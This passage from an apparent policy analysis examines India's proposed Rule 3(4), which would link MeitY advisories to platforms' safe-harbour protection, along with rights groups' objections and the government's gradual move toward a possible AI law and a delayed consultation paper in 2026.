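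The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained that no rule had previously tied advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest them or delay. The amendments make advisories easier to enforce by adding a legal penalty for ignoring them, which is more than a clarification. ThePrint went too far, though, in saying that a platform that lost safe harbour would be liable for "all content" on its systems, since it would lose only a defence.

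The draft did require each advisory to name its legal basis, specify whom it applied to and be consistent with the IT Act and the rules. These limits might have stopped the permission requirement of March 2024, because nothing in the Act or the rules provides for licensing AI models. But the draft did not require a judge to approve an advisory beforehand, and a company that thought one unlawful would have had to disobey it, risk its safe harbour and hope that a court later agreed. Most companies would probably have asked for permission instead.

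Amnesty International argued that advisories should not decide whether a company keeps its legal protection, because they do not go through the parliamentary scrutiny and public consultation that rules receive. It also noted that the draft did not require MeitY to publish advisories, so a platform might remove a user's post because of an instruction the user could never read. Human Rights Watch made a similar objection and said the draft continued a pattern of successive amendments since 2021 that had given the executive more control over online speech. Both organisations called on the government to withdraw the draft.

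Their case against Rule 3(4) is persuasive, mainly because of how section 79 works. Parliament let the government attach conditions to safe harbour through rules, which the government must publish in the Gazette. The draft would have let MeitY add a condition by letter. The government's wish for certainty is reasonable, since companies struggle to tell which advisories matter, but it could provide that certainty by putting important duties into rules, as it had just done for deepfakes.

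In August, after the extended consultation closed, an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring Rule 3(4) into force separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). No notification appears to have followed.

The ministry has continued to issue advisories in the meantime. One, reported in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) on 2 December, calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected and to explain the alleged violation. It partly addresses Human Rights Watch's complaint that users don't learn why their posts disappeared, though it leaves out blocking orders under section 69A. Binding advisories could sometimes help users, since without Rule 3(4) a platform that ignores this one faces no clear penalty.

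### From guidelines to a possible AI law

The government has changed its position on regulating AI more than once. In March 2023 MeitY wanted legal rules for high-risk systems. That September it set up an advisory group on a regulatory framework for India, and it later told the Delhi High Court that it had also formed a subcommittee on AI governance guidelines. The most restrictive step, the permission requirement of March 2024, lasted two weeks. In 2025 the government published AI governance guidelines instead of a bill. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months before October 2026 the government was still saying that India did not need a cross-sector AI law at that stage.

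The government was reluctant to introduce a general law on AI, but it was willing throughout to act on deepfakes. It treated them as a problem of online content, which it could address with the IT Act and its existing rules, and it moved from reminders to binding duties in a little over two years.

That reluctance faded in mid-2026. In June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said a new legal framework might be needed because the current law predated modern AI. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He would not say when a law might appear.

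On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later, he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Headlines about "a new AI law" were premature, because a consultation paper comes well before a bill.

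Commentators were already arguing about the contents. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) recommended following the European Union in setting stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, and holding the state to the same standard as business. The first idea is close to what MeitY put in its 2023 slides. The second would be a bigger change, because the advisories and amendments since then have mostly placed duties on companies and given powers to officials.

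The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, amid wider concern about AI and encryption. Until the paper appears, it is unclear whether the government wants to control AI models before their release, as it briefly tried in March 2024, or regulate only their harmful uses.
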